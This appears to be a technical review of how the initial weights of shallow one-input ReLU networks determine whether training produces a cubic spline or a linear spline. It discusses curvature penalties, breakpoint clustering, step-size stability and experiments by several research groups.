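The N² requirement, however, comes entirely from data points that happen to fall very close together. For evenly spaced data, the necessary width grows only about as fast as N log N. With 21 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, for example, each of the 20 gaps contains a given PyTorch breakpoint with probability 1/40, so the average number of empty gaps is 1.6 at width 100 and below 0.001 at width 400.

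A lonely start guarantees a perfect fit only while the breakpoints stay fixed, because moving breakpoints can leave two data points in the same gap.

### Flat directions and smooth functions

Any parameters that fit the data perfectly have other perfect fits arbitrarily close to them. At zero error, the *Hessian* (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) equals JᵀJ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the N outputs with respect to the 3H + 1 parameters. J has only N rows, so JᵀJ has at most N non-zero eigenvalues. Corollary 3 of the article shows that it has exactly N if the arrangement is lonely and the network can produce straight lines. The loss is then flat, to second order, in the remaining 3H + 1 − N directions.

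For the tent data and a network of width 100, this means 298 of the 301 directions are flat. A hundred of them are the rescalings by α, one for each unit, which do not change the function. The other 198 either change the function only away from the data points or do not change it at all. The preprint gave only an upper bound of 2N − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, which is five in this example.

In their preprint, Sahs and colleagues use the count to explain the well-known observation that flatter minima tend to go with better predictions on new data. They argue that width causes both. Having more units per data point creates more flat directions, and it also spreads the bending over more breakpoints, which lowers the final function's roughness.

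Counting flat directions can explain why flatness and smoothness rise together when the width changes, but not why training should favour one minimum over another in the same network. At a fixed width, a perfect fit with a huge spike between two data points has as many flat directions as the smoothest perfect fit. Counting also ignores how steep the loss is in the N directions that are not flat, and that steepness depends on α, which has no effect on the function. Part of the drop in roughness is also an artefact, because roughness falls with width even when the curve stays the same.

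### From delta-slopes to a cubic spline

Now let the width go to infinity, with a flat start and evenly spaced breakpoints. The roughness of a wide network that follows a smooth curve f is (1/H) ∫ f″(x)²/p(x) dx, so if the breakpoint density p is constant, the perfect fit with the smallest roughness is also the one with the smallest ∫ f″(x)² dx, which is the natural cubic spline. This is Corollary 4 of the article. (The article calls the result a "smoothing spline", a term that usually means a curve that misses the data points slightly in exchange for less bending. This one passes through all of them.)

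The cubic pieces also follow directly from the training equations. After training, each delta-slope is μᵢ = Σ cₙφᵢ(xₙ), where cₙ is the residual at point n summed over training. Among units that face the same way, this sum changes linearly with βᵢ until βᵢ passes a data point, where a term enters or drops out. The final second derivative is therefore piecewise linear with kinks only at the data, and integrating it twice gives cubic pieces.

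Corollary 4 is not quite exact, though, because it assumes that adding a straight line to f adds no roughness. A line's second derivative is zero, so the line doesn't change ∫ f″(x)² dx. But a network without a built-in linear term has to form the line from ReLUs, and the delta-slopes of those ReLUs add to the roughness.

The natural cubic spline through two data points, (−1, −1) and (1, 1), is the line y = x. If the breakpoints are spread evenly from −1 to 1, with half the units facing each way, the infinitely wide network instead learns (9x − x³)/8, which is about 0.547 at x = 0.5, where the line is at 0.5. Spreading the breakpoints from −2 to 2 lowers that output to 0.519, because units with breakpoints beyond the data can add a straight line with only small weight changes. The corollary becomes exact in the limit as the breakpoints extend further past the data.

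Jin and Montúfar deal with this by subtracting a suitable straight line from the targets and proving their theorem for what remains. They note that the theorem still approximately describes training on the original data. Sahs and colleagues instead added data points at −3 and 3 as "pins" when they compared trained networks with splines on the interval from −2 to 2. Without the pins, the networks could pass through the first and last points at different slopes from the spline.

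### Where bending is cheap and where it is expensive

Standard initialisations do not space the breakpoints evenly. Williams and colleagues give a more general result, repeated in the 2022 article, that the network minimises ∫ f″(x)²/p(x) dx, so bending is penalised more where breakpoints are scarce. The factor multiplying f″(x)², here 1/p(x), is the *curvature penalty*. The idea is right, but this formula for the penalty is wrong for most initialisations.

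The problem is that training adjusts v, not μ. Gradient flow on the output weights ends at the perfect fit with the smallest total change in v, and a unit with a large |w| can produce a given delta-slope with a small change in v. Consider the units whose breakpoints fall in a short interval of length dx around x. Together they have to change the slope by f″(x)dx, so Σ |w|v = f″(x)dx if v counts the change from the start. The cheapest way to achieve this is to make each unit's v proportional to its |w|, which costs

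Σ v² = (f″(x)dx)² / Σ w².

There are about H p(x)dx units in the interval, so Σ w² is H p(x)dx times the average of w² among them. The curvature penalty is therefore proportional to

1 / (p(x) E[w² | β = x]),

and it reduces to 1/p(x) only if the average of w² is the same at every breakpoint position. That holds when all |w| are equal.

This agrees with Jin and Montúfar, whose Theorem 1 has the penalty 1/ζ(x) with

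ζ(x) = ∫ |w|³ p(w, −wx) dw,

where p(w, b) is the joint density of an input weight and its bias. One factor of |w| comes from changing variables from b to β and belongs to the breakpoint density. The other two are the w² in the average. The formula in Williams and colleagues has |w| in place of |w|³, which leaves just the breakpoint density.

Their appendix shows how the other two factors were lost. The proof rescales the input from x to ax, where a is the input weight. This multiplies the second derivative by a² and its square by a⁴, and the change of variable in the integral removes one factor, so the result should contain 1/|a|³, but the printed line has 1/|a|. Jin and Montúfar mention this in passing as a minor error caused by a typo, but it makes a large difference away from the origin.

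For normally distributed weights and biases, the average of w² at a breakpoint x is 2σ_b²σ_w²/(σ_b² + σ_w²x²). Multiplying this by the Cauchy density gives

ζ(x) = 2σ_w³σ_b³ / (π(σ_b² + σ_w²x²)²),

as in Jin and Montúfar's Theorem 2. If σ_b = σ_w, the penalty grows as (1 + x²)², so bending at x = 2 costs 25 times as much as bending at the origin. The breakpoint density alone would suggest 5 times. The rest comes from the small input weights that units with distant breakpoints tend to have, which make training change their delta-slopes slowly.

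With uniform weights and biases, the penalty for bending at x is constant for |x| up to a_b/a_w and grows as x⁴ beyond that. In PyTorch's default initialization, a_b/a_w is 1, so the penalty is flat between −1 and 1, but is 16 times larger at x = 2 and 81 times larger at x = 3. Williams and colleagues' statement that independent uniform weights lead to cubic splines is true only if the data lie within the flat range.

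| Hidden-layer initialisation | Cost of bending at x = 2, relative to x = 0 | What 1/p(x) would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ_b = σ_w | 25 | 5 |
| Uniform, a_b = a_w (PyTorch default) | 16 | 4 |
| Uniform, a_b = 2a_w | 1 | 1 |
| w = ±1, breakpoints spread evenly past x = 2 | 1 | 1 |

Jin and Montúfar prove that a suitable initial distribution can produce any curvature penalty, so someone who expects a function to bend mostly in one region could choose a distribution that penalizes bending less there. Drawing each β uniformly over the range of the data makes the penalty constant over that range, because w is then independent of β.

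### Starting from a function that is not flat, and stopping early

In Jin and Montúfar's theorem, the penalty applies to the *change* in curvature. If f₀ is the initial function, a wide network ends near the function g that fits the data and minimises

∫ (g″(x) − f₀″(x))² / ζ(x) dx,

after the adjustment for straight lines. In other words, the network keeps its initial function and adds a smooth correction that takes care of the errors at the data points. The distance between the trained network and g is of order 1/√H. This is Theorem 7 in the language of curves, with the correct penalty.

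Stopping before the error reaches zero also has a predictable effect. After t steps of size η/H, the network approximates the function that minimises

Σ (g(xₙ) − yₙ)² + (1/(ηt)) ∫ (g″(x) − f₀″(x))² / ζ(x) dx.

This is a true smoothing spline. The second term dominates at first, so the correction is nearly straight. That term's weight falls as training continues, until the curve passes through every point. Heiss and colleagues derive a similar correspondence between early stopping and smoothing splines when only the output layer trains.

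### The prediction for the tent data

These results give a number for the three points y = 0, 1, 0 at x = −1, 0, 1. With a flat start and unlimited width, the trained function is a combination Σ cₙK(x, xₙ), where

K(x, x′) = E[(wx + b)₊(wx′ + b)₊]

is the average product of a random unit's outputs at two inputs. K is the *kernel* that gives the kernel regime its name. It includes the cost of straight lines, so the targets need no adjustment.

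For PyTorch's default hidden layer, K(0, 0) = 1/6, K(0, 1) = 17/96, K(1, 1) = 1/3 and K(−1, 1) = 1/12. Fitting the three coefficients to the three targets gives a prediction of 0.669 at x = 0.5. The natural cubic spline gives 0.688 there, and the linear spline gives 0.5. With Gaussian weights and σ_b = σ_w, the prediction is 0.641, because bending is penalized least at the origin, which makes the peak a little sharper.

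A real PyTorch network's initial function isn't perfectly flat, so it leaves a random remainder between the data points, with a standard deviation of 0.024 at x = 0.5. Before training, we can therefore predict that the trained output of a very wide network at that point will be 0.669, give or take a few hundredths. The linear spline's value is seven standard deviations from this prediction.

If the weights and biases are uniform but have He's larger variance of 2, and the output weights have variance 2/H, the average prediction stays at 0.669, but the remainder grows sixfold, to 0.14. The initial distribution still determines the average of the trained functions, but a single draw could easily give an output close to 0.5 at that point.

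## What do the initial weights still determine when the breakpoints move?

The prediction of 0.669 for the tent data holds only if the breakpoints don't move. If they gather at the data points, the output at x = 0.5 is 0.5. No formula covers the cases in between. The initial weights still determine how far the breakpoints can move and their initial direction. Theorems describe where they end up in a few special cases.

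### When a small α frees the breakpoints

On its active side, a unit contributes μx + c, where c = −μβ. A small weight scale α makes the output weight v large compared with w and b, so v changes very little in proportion to its size. The gradient-flow equations then reduce to

dμ/dt ≈ v²Q, dc/dt ≈ v²R.

The breakpoint is −c/μ, so in the *adaptive regime*, where μ is small, a slight change in c moves it a long way.

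A small α is not enough to move most breakpoints far, because the delta-slopes also have to start small. In a He network of width 100, a typical delta-slope is 0.2. The tent needs a total slope change of 2, or 0.02 per unit if all the units share it equally. Changing c by 0.02 shifts a breakpoint by 0.1 if μ = 0.2, and by a full unit if μ = 0.02. At width 10,000, each unit's share falls to 0.0002 but a typical delta-slope falls only to 0.02, so the typical shift is 0.01. In a very wide He network, most breakpoints therefore stay near their starting positions however small α is. Williams and colleagues avoid this in their analysis of the adaptive regime by averaging the units' outputs instead of adding them. Each delta-slope then starts at about 1/H, the same order as the unit's share of the slope change.

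### The loss as a function of one breakpoint

Suppose everything in the network is fixed except the breakpoint β of one right-facing unit with slope μ, and the rest of the network leaves a residual gₙ at each data point xₙ. Each point to the right of β adds ½(gₙ − μ(xₙ − β))² to the loss, and each point to the left adds ½gₙ². While β moves between two neighbouring data points, the same points stay to its right, so the loss is a parabola in β. When β reaches a data point, the unit's output there is zero and both expressions equal ½gₙ², so the parabolas on either side meet without a jump.

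The slope of the loss is μR, where R is again the sum of the residuals over the active points. As β crosses xₙ from left to right, rₙ drops out of that sum, so the slope can change abruptly and even reverse. Theorem 3 in the 2022 article sorts the data points into three types:

- A *passing* point has a slope of the same sign on both sides, so the breakpoint moves straight through.
- An *attracting* point has a downhill slope towards it from both sides.
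- A *repelling* point has a downhill slope away from it on both sides.

For the tent data, suppose the rest of the network outputs the mean target, 1/3, everywhere. The residuals are then −1/3, 2/3 and −1/3. The table shows how the data point at x = 0 affects a right-facing unit with a small delta-slope. In the last row, the target at x = 1 is 1 instead of 0.

| Delta-slope μ | Target at x = 1 | Lowest point of the parabola for β < 0 | Lowest point of the parabola for β > 0 | Type of the data point at 0 |
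|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 2.17 | −2.33 | attracting |
| +0.1 | 0 | −1.17 | 4.33 | repelling |
| −0.1 | 1 | 7.17 | 7.67 | passing |

In the top row, a breakpoint to the left of 0 slides right, towards 2.17. Once it crosses 0, the other parabola applies, which slopes down towards −2.33. The breakpoint therefore stays at 0, although neither parabola has its minimum there.

The example also shows that a data point attracts a unit only if the point's residual is larger than the sum of the residuals beyond it and has the opposite sign. The unit must also bend the graph in the direction that reduces the error. The target at 0 lies above the current output, so the point attracts units that can form a peak there and repels units that would form a valley.

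Theorem 3 describes a slice through the loss in which μ stays constant, but gradient flow changes β and μ together. It moves the breakpoint at a velocity of −(v/w) Σ rₘ(1 + βxₘ), so each residual is multiplied by an extra factor of 1 + βxₘ. At β = 0 that factor is 1, so the table is also correct for the real flow. Elsewhere the table and the flow can disagree. Suppose the residuals are 1 at x = −1 and −0.5 at x = 2, and a right-facing unit has a small negative delta-slope. By Theorem 3 the point at −1 is attracting, because the sum of the active residuals is 0.5 on its left and −0.5 on its right. In the flow, the factors at β = −1 are 2 and −1, so the sums are 2.5 and 0.5, and the breakpoint passes through because both are positive.

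Williams and colleagues give the correct condition for the flow, with these factors included. Their Lemma 2, which is meant to restate it, keeps the requirement on the size of the residual but omits the one on its sign. As printed, the lemma would also include points that breakpoints simply pass.

### How clusters form and break up

If the residuals on the tent data stay in the proportions −1, 2, −1, we can follow the breakpoints. When a unit has a negative output weight and a breakpoint between −1 and 1, its breakpoint moves to 0, whichever way the unit faces. When the output weight is positive, the breakpoint moves away from 0 until it has passed −1 or 1. The unit is then active on all the data or on none of it, and the flow no longer moves it. This leaves no breakpoint strictly between neighbouring data points, so the graph is straight between them. If the network also fits the data, it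 computes the tent.

The same reasoning links clustering to linear splines in general. If all of a network's breakpoints within the data range sit on data points, the network's graph is a straight line between each pair of neighbouring points. If it also fits every point, it is the linear spline. If clusters form at too few points, the graph is still a chain of straight segments, but it misses some of the data.

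Breakpoints move in groups because units with the same signs of v and w share exactly the same sum Σ rₘ(1 + βxₘ) at a given position. Sahs and colleagues offer a heuristic argument for why the groups settle at particular places. Training removes broad errors early, so the remaining residuals roughly cancel over large regions, and the sum changes sign near places where the residual is locally largest. The argument treats the data as continuous and drops a term that should be small if the cancellation is good. It does not prove that a cluster will form or that an attracting point will last long enough for breakpoints to reach it.

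Their worked example fits a curved target from a nearly flat start, and follows it from t = 0 to t = 100,000:

- **At t = 1,000,** the network matches the target's average but is still much too flat. The sum changes sign near two of three places that the article calls inflection points. (They are presumably the target's sharpest bends, since a true inflection point has no curvature.)
- **At t = 4,000,** the sum changes sign at all three places and clusters have begun to form. The network already fits the leftmost bend fairly well, so breakpoints there have slowed down and most will probably never reach a cluster.
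- **At t = 10,000,** there are tight clusters near the two bends on the right.
- **At t = 100,000,** the clusters have spread out. Once the graph reached the target at the clusters, the largest errors were in the curved stretches between them, and breakpoints moved there.

The final fit is therefore not a linear spline, even though the breakpoints formed tight clusters during training. Their positions partway through training can suggest the wrong final function.

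Clusters can also shift or split, which the preprint by Sahs and colleagues attributes to changes in a data point's type. If an attracting point becomes a passing point, the cluster moves in one direction. If it becomes a repelling point, the cluster splits in two. For a unit whose delta-slope keeps its sign, a point can change from attracting to repelling only if its residual changes sign, for example because the network has overshot the target. A point changes type at slightly different times for different units, so a cluster often spreads out instead of moving together.

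### The predicted sequence as α rises

Sahs and colleagues expect three kinds of result as α rises from near zero:

1. **An underfitting linear spline.** Tight clusters form at some data points, while breakpoints pass others.
2. **An interpolating linear spline.** Looser concentrations form near the data points, and the graph comes close to joining all of them with straight lines.
3. **A natural cubic spline.** The breakpoints hardly move, and many units share the bending.

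A theorem supports only the last stage, under the conditions on breakpoint spacing and straight lines from the previous section. The researchers observed the other two patterns in experiments, then explained them using the three types of data point. They argue in the preprint that small delta-slopes make the loss insensitive to the position of any single breakpoint. Neighbouring breakpoints then tend to agree on the type of each data point, and the types last longer.

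There is no formula for the values of α at which one stage ends and the next begins. Those values must depend on the width and the initial delta-slopes, because both affect how far the breakpoints move. The middle stage can also be missing, as it was when Sahs and colleagues used a standard He initialisation. Williams and colleagues leave open how to describe the transition between the kernel and adaptive regimes precisely.

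### Theorems for small initial weights

Maennel and colleagues prove the most general theorem for the adaptive end. They multiply all the initial weights by a factor λ and let λ go to zero, which also shrinks the initial function to zero, whereas reducing α leaves the initial function unchanged. The two limits coincide only if every output weight starts at zero.

While the weights are tiny, the network's output is close to zero, so the residuals nearly equal the targets. Each unit then moves independently of the others, and its pair (w, b) turns towards one of a finite set of directions that depend only on the data. For a network with one input, each direction corresponds to a breakpoint position and an orientation. The position can be an attracting data point, or a place between data points where R + βQ = 0. The units become large enough to reduce the error only after they have lined up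 with these directions.

Maennel and colleagues prove that for almost every set of initial weights, the final function in this limit is one of finitely many, however wide the network is. With K data points on a line, each of these functions has at most 2K + 1 kinks. The initial weights determine which of the possible directions contain units. In a wide network with random weights, nearly every direction will contain some, so the details of the initial distribution should hardly matter.

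The theorem does not guarantee a good fit. If all the inputs lie between −1 and 1 and all the targets are positive, the only available direction makes a unit active on all the data, so the network computes a straight line across the data. For the tent raised by 1, with targets 1, 2 and 1, that line is constant at 4/3. Training stops there because this is the least-squares line for the three points, so the gradient is zero. This is an extreme case of the underfitting linear spline.

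This outcome depends on how the offset b₀ is represented. Maennel and colleagues use an ordinary hidden unit, which also starts tiny. A separate offset that trains at normal speed would reach 4/3 long before the hidden units grew. The residuals would then be −1/3, 2/3 and −1/3, which would move breakpoints to 0 and produce the tent.

When weights are small but not infinitesimal, fits are usually better than the theorem would lead us to expect. Maennel and colleagues trained a network with a range of λ on five points whose targets alternated between 1 and 0. The fitted curves grew straighter as λ fell from 0.8 to 0.2, and from 0.1 downwards they looked like the linear spline.

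Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, prove that training reaches zero error under much stricter assumptions. The input vectors must be orthogonal, and the initial weights must be small and *balanced*, meaning that each unit's output weight has the same magnitude as its vector of input weights. Some units must also start in each of two particular regions. The units first align, then one group grows to fit the positive targets and another to fit the negative ones. As the initial scale goes to zero, the trained network approaches the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights.

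Requiring orthogonal data is very restrictive for networks with one input and a bias. The bias acts as a second input that always equals 1, so two data points x and x′ are orthogonal only if xx′ = −1. At most two points can be mutually orthogonal, so the tent's three points can't meet the requirement. Boursier and colleagues expect the result to hold more widely, but they call the extension a major challenge because, on general data, units can keep turning as they grow.

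Even if it did hold more widely, the learned function would not always be a linear spline. Safran, Vardi and Lee (2022), in *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, note that the linear spline has the smallest sum of squared weights when biases are left out of the sum, but that other functions can have the same sum. For example, take y = x² at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The linear spline has slopes of 1, 3 and 5, with kinks at 1 and 2. The line y = x up to x = 1.5, followed by y = 5x − 6, also passes through all four points but has only one kink. Both have a total change of slope of 4, so the two functions tie, but at x = 1.5 the linear spline equals 2.5 and the other function equals 1.5. If the sum includes biases, as it does in the theorem by Boursier and colleagues, the function with one kink has a slightly smaller sum.

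Safran and colleagues prove a bound on the number of straight pieces for a different task, classifying inputs into two classes with the logistic or exponential loss. Suppose a network with r units could label the data correctly. Once the average loss falls below 1/n, where n is the number of data points, gradient flow approaches a function with at most 32r + 67 pieces, whatever the trained network's width and initial weights. The bound is loose, since it allows 163 pieces when r = 3.

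The initial weights matter little in this case because these losses never reach zero at finite weights. The weights keep growing, so their starting values become negligible in comparison, whereas training with the squared loss stops at a finite distance from the start. Safran and colleagues still need a condition on the initial weights to guarantee that the loss gets below 1/n. Unlike a small start, this condition requires very large hidden weights and very small output weights, so that the breakpoints hardly move until the network classifies every point correctly.

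Later work uses uneven scales deliberately. *Get rich quick* (2024) derives exact solutions for a minimal model that can move between the two regimes. In nonlinear networks, initial weights that make the earlier layers learn faster can speed up feature learning. A small α has this effect in a network with one hidden layer because it speeds up w and b relative to v. In linear networks, by contrast, fast feature learning requires balanced layers.

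More recent sources still describe small initial weights similarly. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) presents early alignment as a bias towards functions that need few distinct units, provided the data allow only a few directions, and describes the extension to networks with more than one hidden layer as wide open. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) again studies the orthogonal inputs used by Boursier and colleagues.

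### Step size and noise also select solutions

All these theorems assume gradient flow. The main objection to predicting a network from its initial weights is that the step size and the noise from random batches also affect where training ends, and neither can be inferred from those weights.

Near a minimum, each gradient descent step of size η multiplies the displacement along a direction of curvature κ by 1 − ηκ. If κ = 30 and η = 0.1, the factor is −2, so the distance from the minimum doubles at every step. Gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if the minimum's *sharpness*, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian there, is at most 2/η.

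Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, turn this into a statement about the function. For a network with one input that fits its data perfectly, they prove that any stable minimum satisfies

∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2.

The weight g(x) depends only on the input data. It is largest near the middle of the data and zero outside their range. The bound holds for every initialisation and width. It uses a loss averaged over the data, so a step size for the summed loss must first be multiplied by the number of data points.

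For the three tent points, g(x) = (√2/9)(1 − |x|) between −1 and 1. This gives the following limits for the curves from the start of the report:

| Curve | Weighted bending | Largest step size the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| Linear spline (tent) | 0.31 | 1.23 |
| Natural cubic spline (arch) | 0.31 | 1.23 |
| Tent plus 10 sin(πx) | 10.2 | 0.094 |

At step sizes above 0.094, training cannot settle on a network that closely follows the oscillating curve, whatever the initial weights. But the bound doesn't distinguish the tent from the arch, because every curve through these three points that only bends downwards between −1 and 1 has the same weighted bending. For these data, the step size can rule out wildly oscillating functions, but something else, such as the initial weights, has to determine whether the result is a linear or a cubic spline.

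The bound also assumes that no kink lies exactly on a data point, but clusters form at data points. A second theorem by Mulayoff and colleagues allows such kinks but adds a term that grows with the number of surplus units per data point. For the tent in a network of width 100, that term is at least 50, so the theorem excludes very little.

In their experiments, gradient descent from the same initial weights reached different functions with different step sizes, and larger steps gave smoother functions. In another run, they tripled the step size when training was close to a minimum. The loss jumped, and training ended at a different minimum with a smoother function.

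### Which one dominates?

When the breakpoints stay fixed and training is stable, the final function depends on the initial weights but not on the step size or the noise from random batches, which affect the speed of training. Every step of gradient descent changes the delta-slopes in the same N directions as gradient flow, where N is the number of data points. If the steps are small enough to converge, both methods reach the same solution, the one nearest to the initialization. This also holds for random batches, because each batch uses a subset of the same directions.

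We can estimate the largest stable step from the initial weights. For the tent data and a default PyTorch network of width 100, the kernel from the previous section gives a sharpness of about 20, so the limit is about 0.1. Raising α to 10 multiplies the sharpness by nearly 100 and lowers the limit to about 0.001. A very small α also requires small steps, because the terms with v² grow as 1/α². Training at a fixed step size therefore can't reach either extreme of α. If the step is too large for the solution that gradient flow would reach, gradient descent must either end somewhere flatter or diverge.

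When the breakpoints move, step size and noise can both affect which function the network learns. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021) shows that stability under random batches tends to constrain higher moments of the gradient noise as well as the sharpness.

The step size matters most when there are many noisy data points. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, study n evenly spaced inputs whose targets are pure noise with standard deviation σ. Neighbouring targets differ by about σ over a gap proportional to 1/n, so a curve through all of them has slopes of order σn. The slope changes by about that much at each point, so the total bending is of order σn². They prove that gradient descent cannot settle on any perfect fit unless the step size shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², however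 wide the network is.

With σ = 0.1 and inputs between −1 and 1, the bound allows the linear spline through 20 such points at step sizes up to roughly 0.6. For 200 points, the limit is roughly 0.007. At step sizes above the limit, the prediction from the initial weights fails because its first assumption, that the trained network passes through the data, no longer holds.

Qiao and colleagues also extend the bound on bending to networks that don't fit their data perfectly. In their simulations, larger steps gave linear splines with fewer kinks, so a large step size can have a similar effect to a small α. They prove that stable solutions can approach the true function at a rate of about n^(−4/5) away from the edges of the data, whereas no method in the kernel regime can guarantee better than n^(−2/3). The faster rate assumes that training finds a solution with a lower training error than the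 true function. This condition held in their simulations over a wide range of step sizes, but they haven't proved that it always holds for gradient descent.

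## How well do the predictions match trained shallow networks?

Wide networks whose breakpoints hardly move end up close to the curve the theory predicts. The evidence for the other predictions is weaker. Most of it comes from Sahs and colleagues, who ran each experiment only four or five times and sometimes chose the initialisation to suit the theory.

### Do wide networks reach the calculated curve?

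Jin and Montúfar ran the most direct test by training networks on five points, with targets alternating between 1.5 and 0.5 at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The input weights were uniform on ±1 and the biases on ±2. This makes the curvature penalty constant across the data, so the predicted curve is the natural cubic spline. To start from an exactly flat function, they gave every hidden unit a duplicate with the opposite output weight. They ran gradient descent until the loss changed by less than 10⁻⁸ between steps, then measured the largest vertical distance between the network and the spline.

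That distance fell in proportion to 1/√H, as their theorem predicts, so a network four times as wide was about half as far from the spline. The learning rate they needed fell as 1/H, which also fits the theory, because the sharpness of the loss grows in proportion to width in the kernel regime.

With standard normal weights and biases, the penalty on bending is smallest at the origin, which changes the predicted curve. For the five points above, the predicted output at x = 1.5 is 0.89, compared with 0.73 for the natural cubic spline. If the penalty depended only on the density of breakpoints, as in the formula of Williams and colleagues, the prediction would be 0.82. Jin and Montúfar used the full penalty, and the error again shrank as the networks widened, whereas a wrong penalty would have left some error however wide the networks became.

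In one of their experiments, which added the line 10x + 10 to the targets, the error stopped falling at widths above 1,280. The predicted curve does not account for having to build that line from ReLUs. The remaining gap was slight, but they expect it to grow for steeper lines.

Another experiment tested whether training every weight gives nearly the same function as training only the output weights. It used two networks with identical initial weights and trained one each way. The difference between the learned functions shrank as H^(−3/2), where H is the network's width, so quadrupling the width cut the difference by a factor of eight. This is faster than the 1/H rate already proved for a linear approximation of the network.

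Because the networks started from a flat function, the comparison doesn't test the prediction that ordinary networks should scatter around the calculated curve, since each keeps most of its own initial function.

Williams and colleagues fitted ten points from a square wave with more and more units, and the fit again approached a cubic spline. They trained only the output weights, though, so the breakpoints could not have moved. In an experiment closer to ordinary practice, they fitted 20 samples of a sine wave with 20, 200 and 2,000 units, starting from PyTorch's default initialisation. The breakpoints adapted to the data in the narrowest network, and did so less as the width grew. Both results are given as plots without error figures, so they show only qualitative agreement with the theory.

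### Does α select the type of spline?

Sahs and colleagues tested their predicted sequence, from an underfitting linear spline to an interpolating one and then a cubic spline, on networks of 1,000 units. The data were 21 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2, plus the two "pins" at ±3, with all targets drawn at random between −2 and 2. One set of runs used starting input weights of ±1, evenly spaced breakpoints and output weights of zero, and the other used He initialisation. The table gives the average vertical distance between the trained network and each spline, over five random seeds.

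| α | Even breakpoints: to linear spline | Even breakpoints: to cubic spline | He: to linear spline | He: to cubic spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.251 | 0.326 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| 1 | 0.137 | 0.199 | 0.134 | 0.211 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.117 | 0.132 | 0.209 |
| 10 | 0.122 | 0.034 | 0.115 | 0.088 |
| 100 | 0.159 | 0.030 | 0.161 | 0.056 |

For scale, the two splines must be between 0.13 and 0.15 apart on average if every run with even breakpoints used the same five data sets. This follows from applying the triangle inequality to the distances at α = 3 and α = 100. At α = 3, the network with even breakpoints is four times closer to the linear spline than to the cubic one. At α = 100, it is five times closer to the cubic spline than to the linear one. The smaller distance at each α varies by only about 0.01 between seeds, so five runs are enough to establish both results for this set-up.

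At α = 3, the root-mean-square distance between the network and the linear spline is 0.075, or 2.5 times the average distance. Root-mean-square distance gives large errors more weight, so the network must be close to the spline in most places and far from it in a few.

These runs used *Adam*, a variant of gradient descent that rescales each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients. The theorem behind the cubic spline doesn't cover Adam, because the rescaling can move the delta-slopes outside the N directions that gradient descent is confined to. The close match at α = 100 is therefore somewhat better than the theory guarantees.

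Adam also affects the α at which one stage gives way to the next. An Adam step rarely moves a weight by more than the learning rate, which was 6 × 10⁻⁶ for α of 1 or more. If each of the 50,000 epochs was a single step, no weight could move much more than 0.3 in total. At α = 3, the input weights start at ±3, so a breakpoint near the origin could move by about 0.1, which is half the spacing of the data and just enough to reach the nearest data point. At α = 10, it could move by only 0.03. From this limit on movement alone, we'd expect the change from a linear to a cubic spline to fall between these two values, and a longer run or a higher learning rate might well shift it to a larger α.

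The same limit casts doubt on the result at α = 1, where some of the underfitting may be due to unfinished training. Random targets 0.2 apart require a slope change of about 14 at a typical data point. With output weights capped at about 0.3 and input weights at about 1.3, the 50 or so units in each gap could change the slope by at most about 20, and only if every weight moved in one direction throughout training.

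At α = 0.1, the learning rate was five times higher and this limit matters much less. Maennel and colleagues proved that very small initial weights can lead to a function that misses some of the data, which is consistent with the poor fit at this α. But Sahs and colleagues say they trained all these networks to nearly zero training loss, which can't be true of a network that underfits. Without the training loss for each α, it is hard to say how far from the data the networks ended up.

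### What happens under He initialisation?

The He runs show no stage where the trained network matches the interpolating linear spline. The smallest distance to that spline was 0.115, at α = 10, and that network was even closer to the cubic spline. The 2022 article lists α = 10 under He initialisation as a case of "excellent agreement" with the linear spline, then reports that this stage disappears. The numbers support the second statement, but the experiment used only five values of α and could have missed a narrow linear stage between 3 and 10.

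The article also reports that the generalisation error is higher under He initialisation at every α, but in the table the He networks were clearly worse only from α = 3 upwards, measured by the distance to the nearer spline. At α = 0.1, they were closer to both splines than the networks with even breakpoints. At α = 1, they were closer to the linear spline by 0.003 and further from the cubic one by 0.012. The differences at these two values of α are smaller than the variation between seeds.

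"Generalisation error" is also a misleading name for these distances, because the targets were random numbers and there was no true function between the data points against which to measure a network's error.

The natural cubic spline is also the wrong curve to compare the He runs with, because a He network doesn't start flat and bends most easily near the origin. A distance of 0.056 from that spline at α = 100 is therefore compatible with the theory but doesn't test it. Jin and Montúfar's Gaussian experiments come closer to a test because they use the curve predicted for their initialisation.

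Williams and colleagues independently support the broader claim that the scale of the weights changes the type of fit. They fitted a sinusoid for 10,000 epochs at several values of v² − w² − b², which training leaves unchanged. Across these values, the fits changed from smooth curves to curves with breakpoints clustered at the samples. They froze one layer at the two extremes, so only the runs at intermediate values test whether ordinary training behaves this way. They also rescaled a network's weights without changing its initial function, and training led to a very different fit.

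### Does it help to put breakpoints where the target curves?

Sahs and colleagues tested their prediction that standard initialisations make curvature far from the origin hard to fit. They trained networks with 21 hidden units on points spaced 0.01 apart between −2 and 2. One group of networks started from the PyTorch default. For the other, they drew the breakpoints uniformly over the interval and chose the delta-slopes to keep the initial function almost the same as the default's. This design is good because it separates the effect of the breakpoints' positions from the effect of the initial function's shape.

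If the default weights and biases were uniform on ±1, the average network started with 10.5 breakpoints between −1 and 1, about five in the outer half of the data interval, and about five outside it. Spreading the breakpoints evenly across the interval keeps the number between −1 and 1 the same and doubles the number in the outer half by moving in those that were outside the data.

On a sine, the test loss fell from 4.10 ± 2.25 to 2.28 ± 0.46 over five runs. A difference in means this large would arise by chance about one time in seven, so the improvement is plausible but not established. The drop in the spread is more convincing, and gaps between breakpoints explain it. In about one default network in eight, the stretch from −2 to −1 or the one from 1 to 2 has no breakpoint, compared with fewer than one in 200 when the breakpoints are evenly spread.

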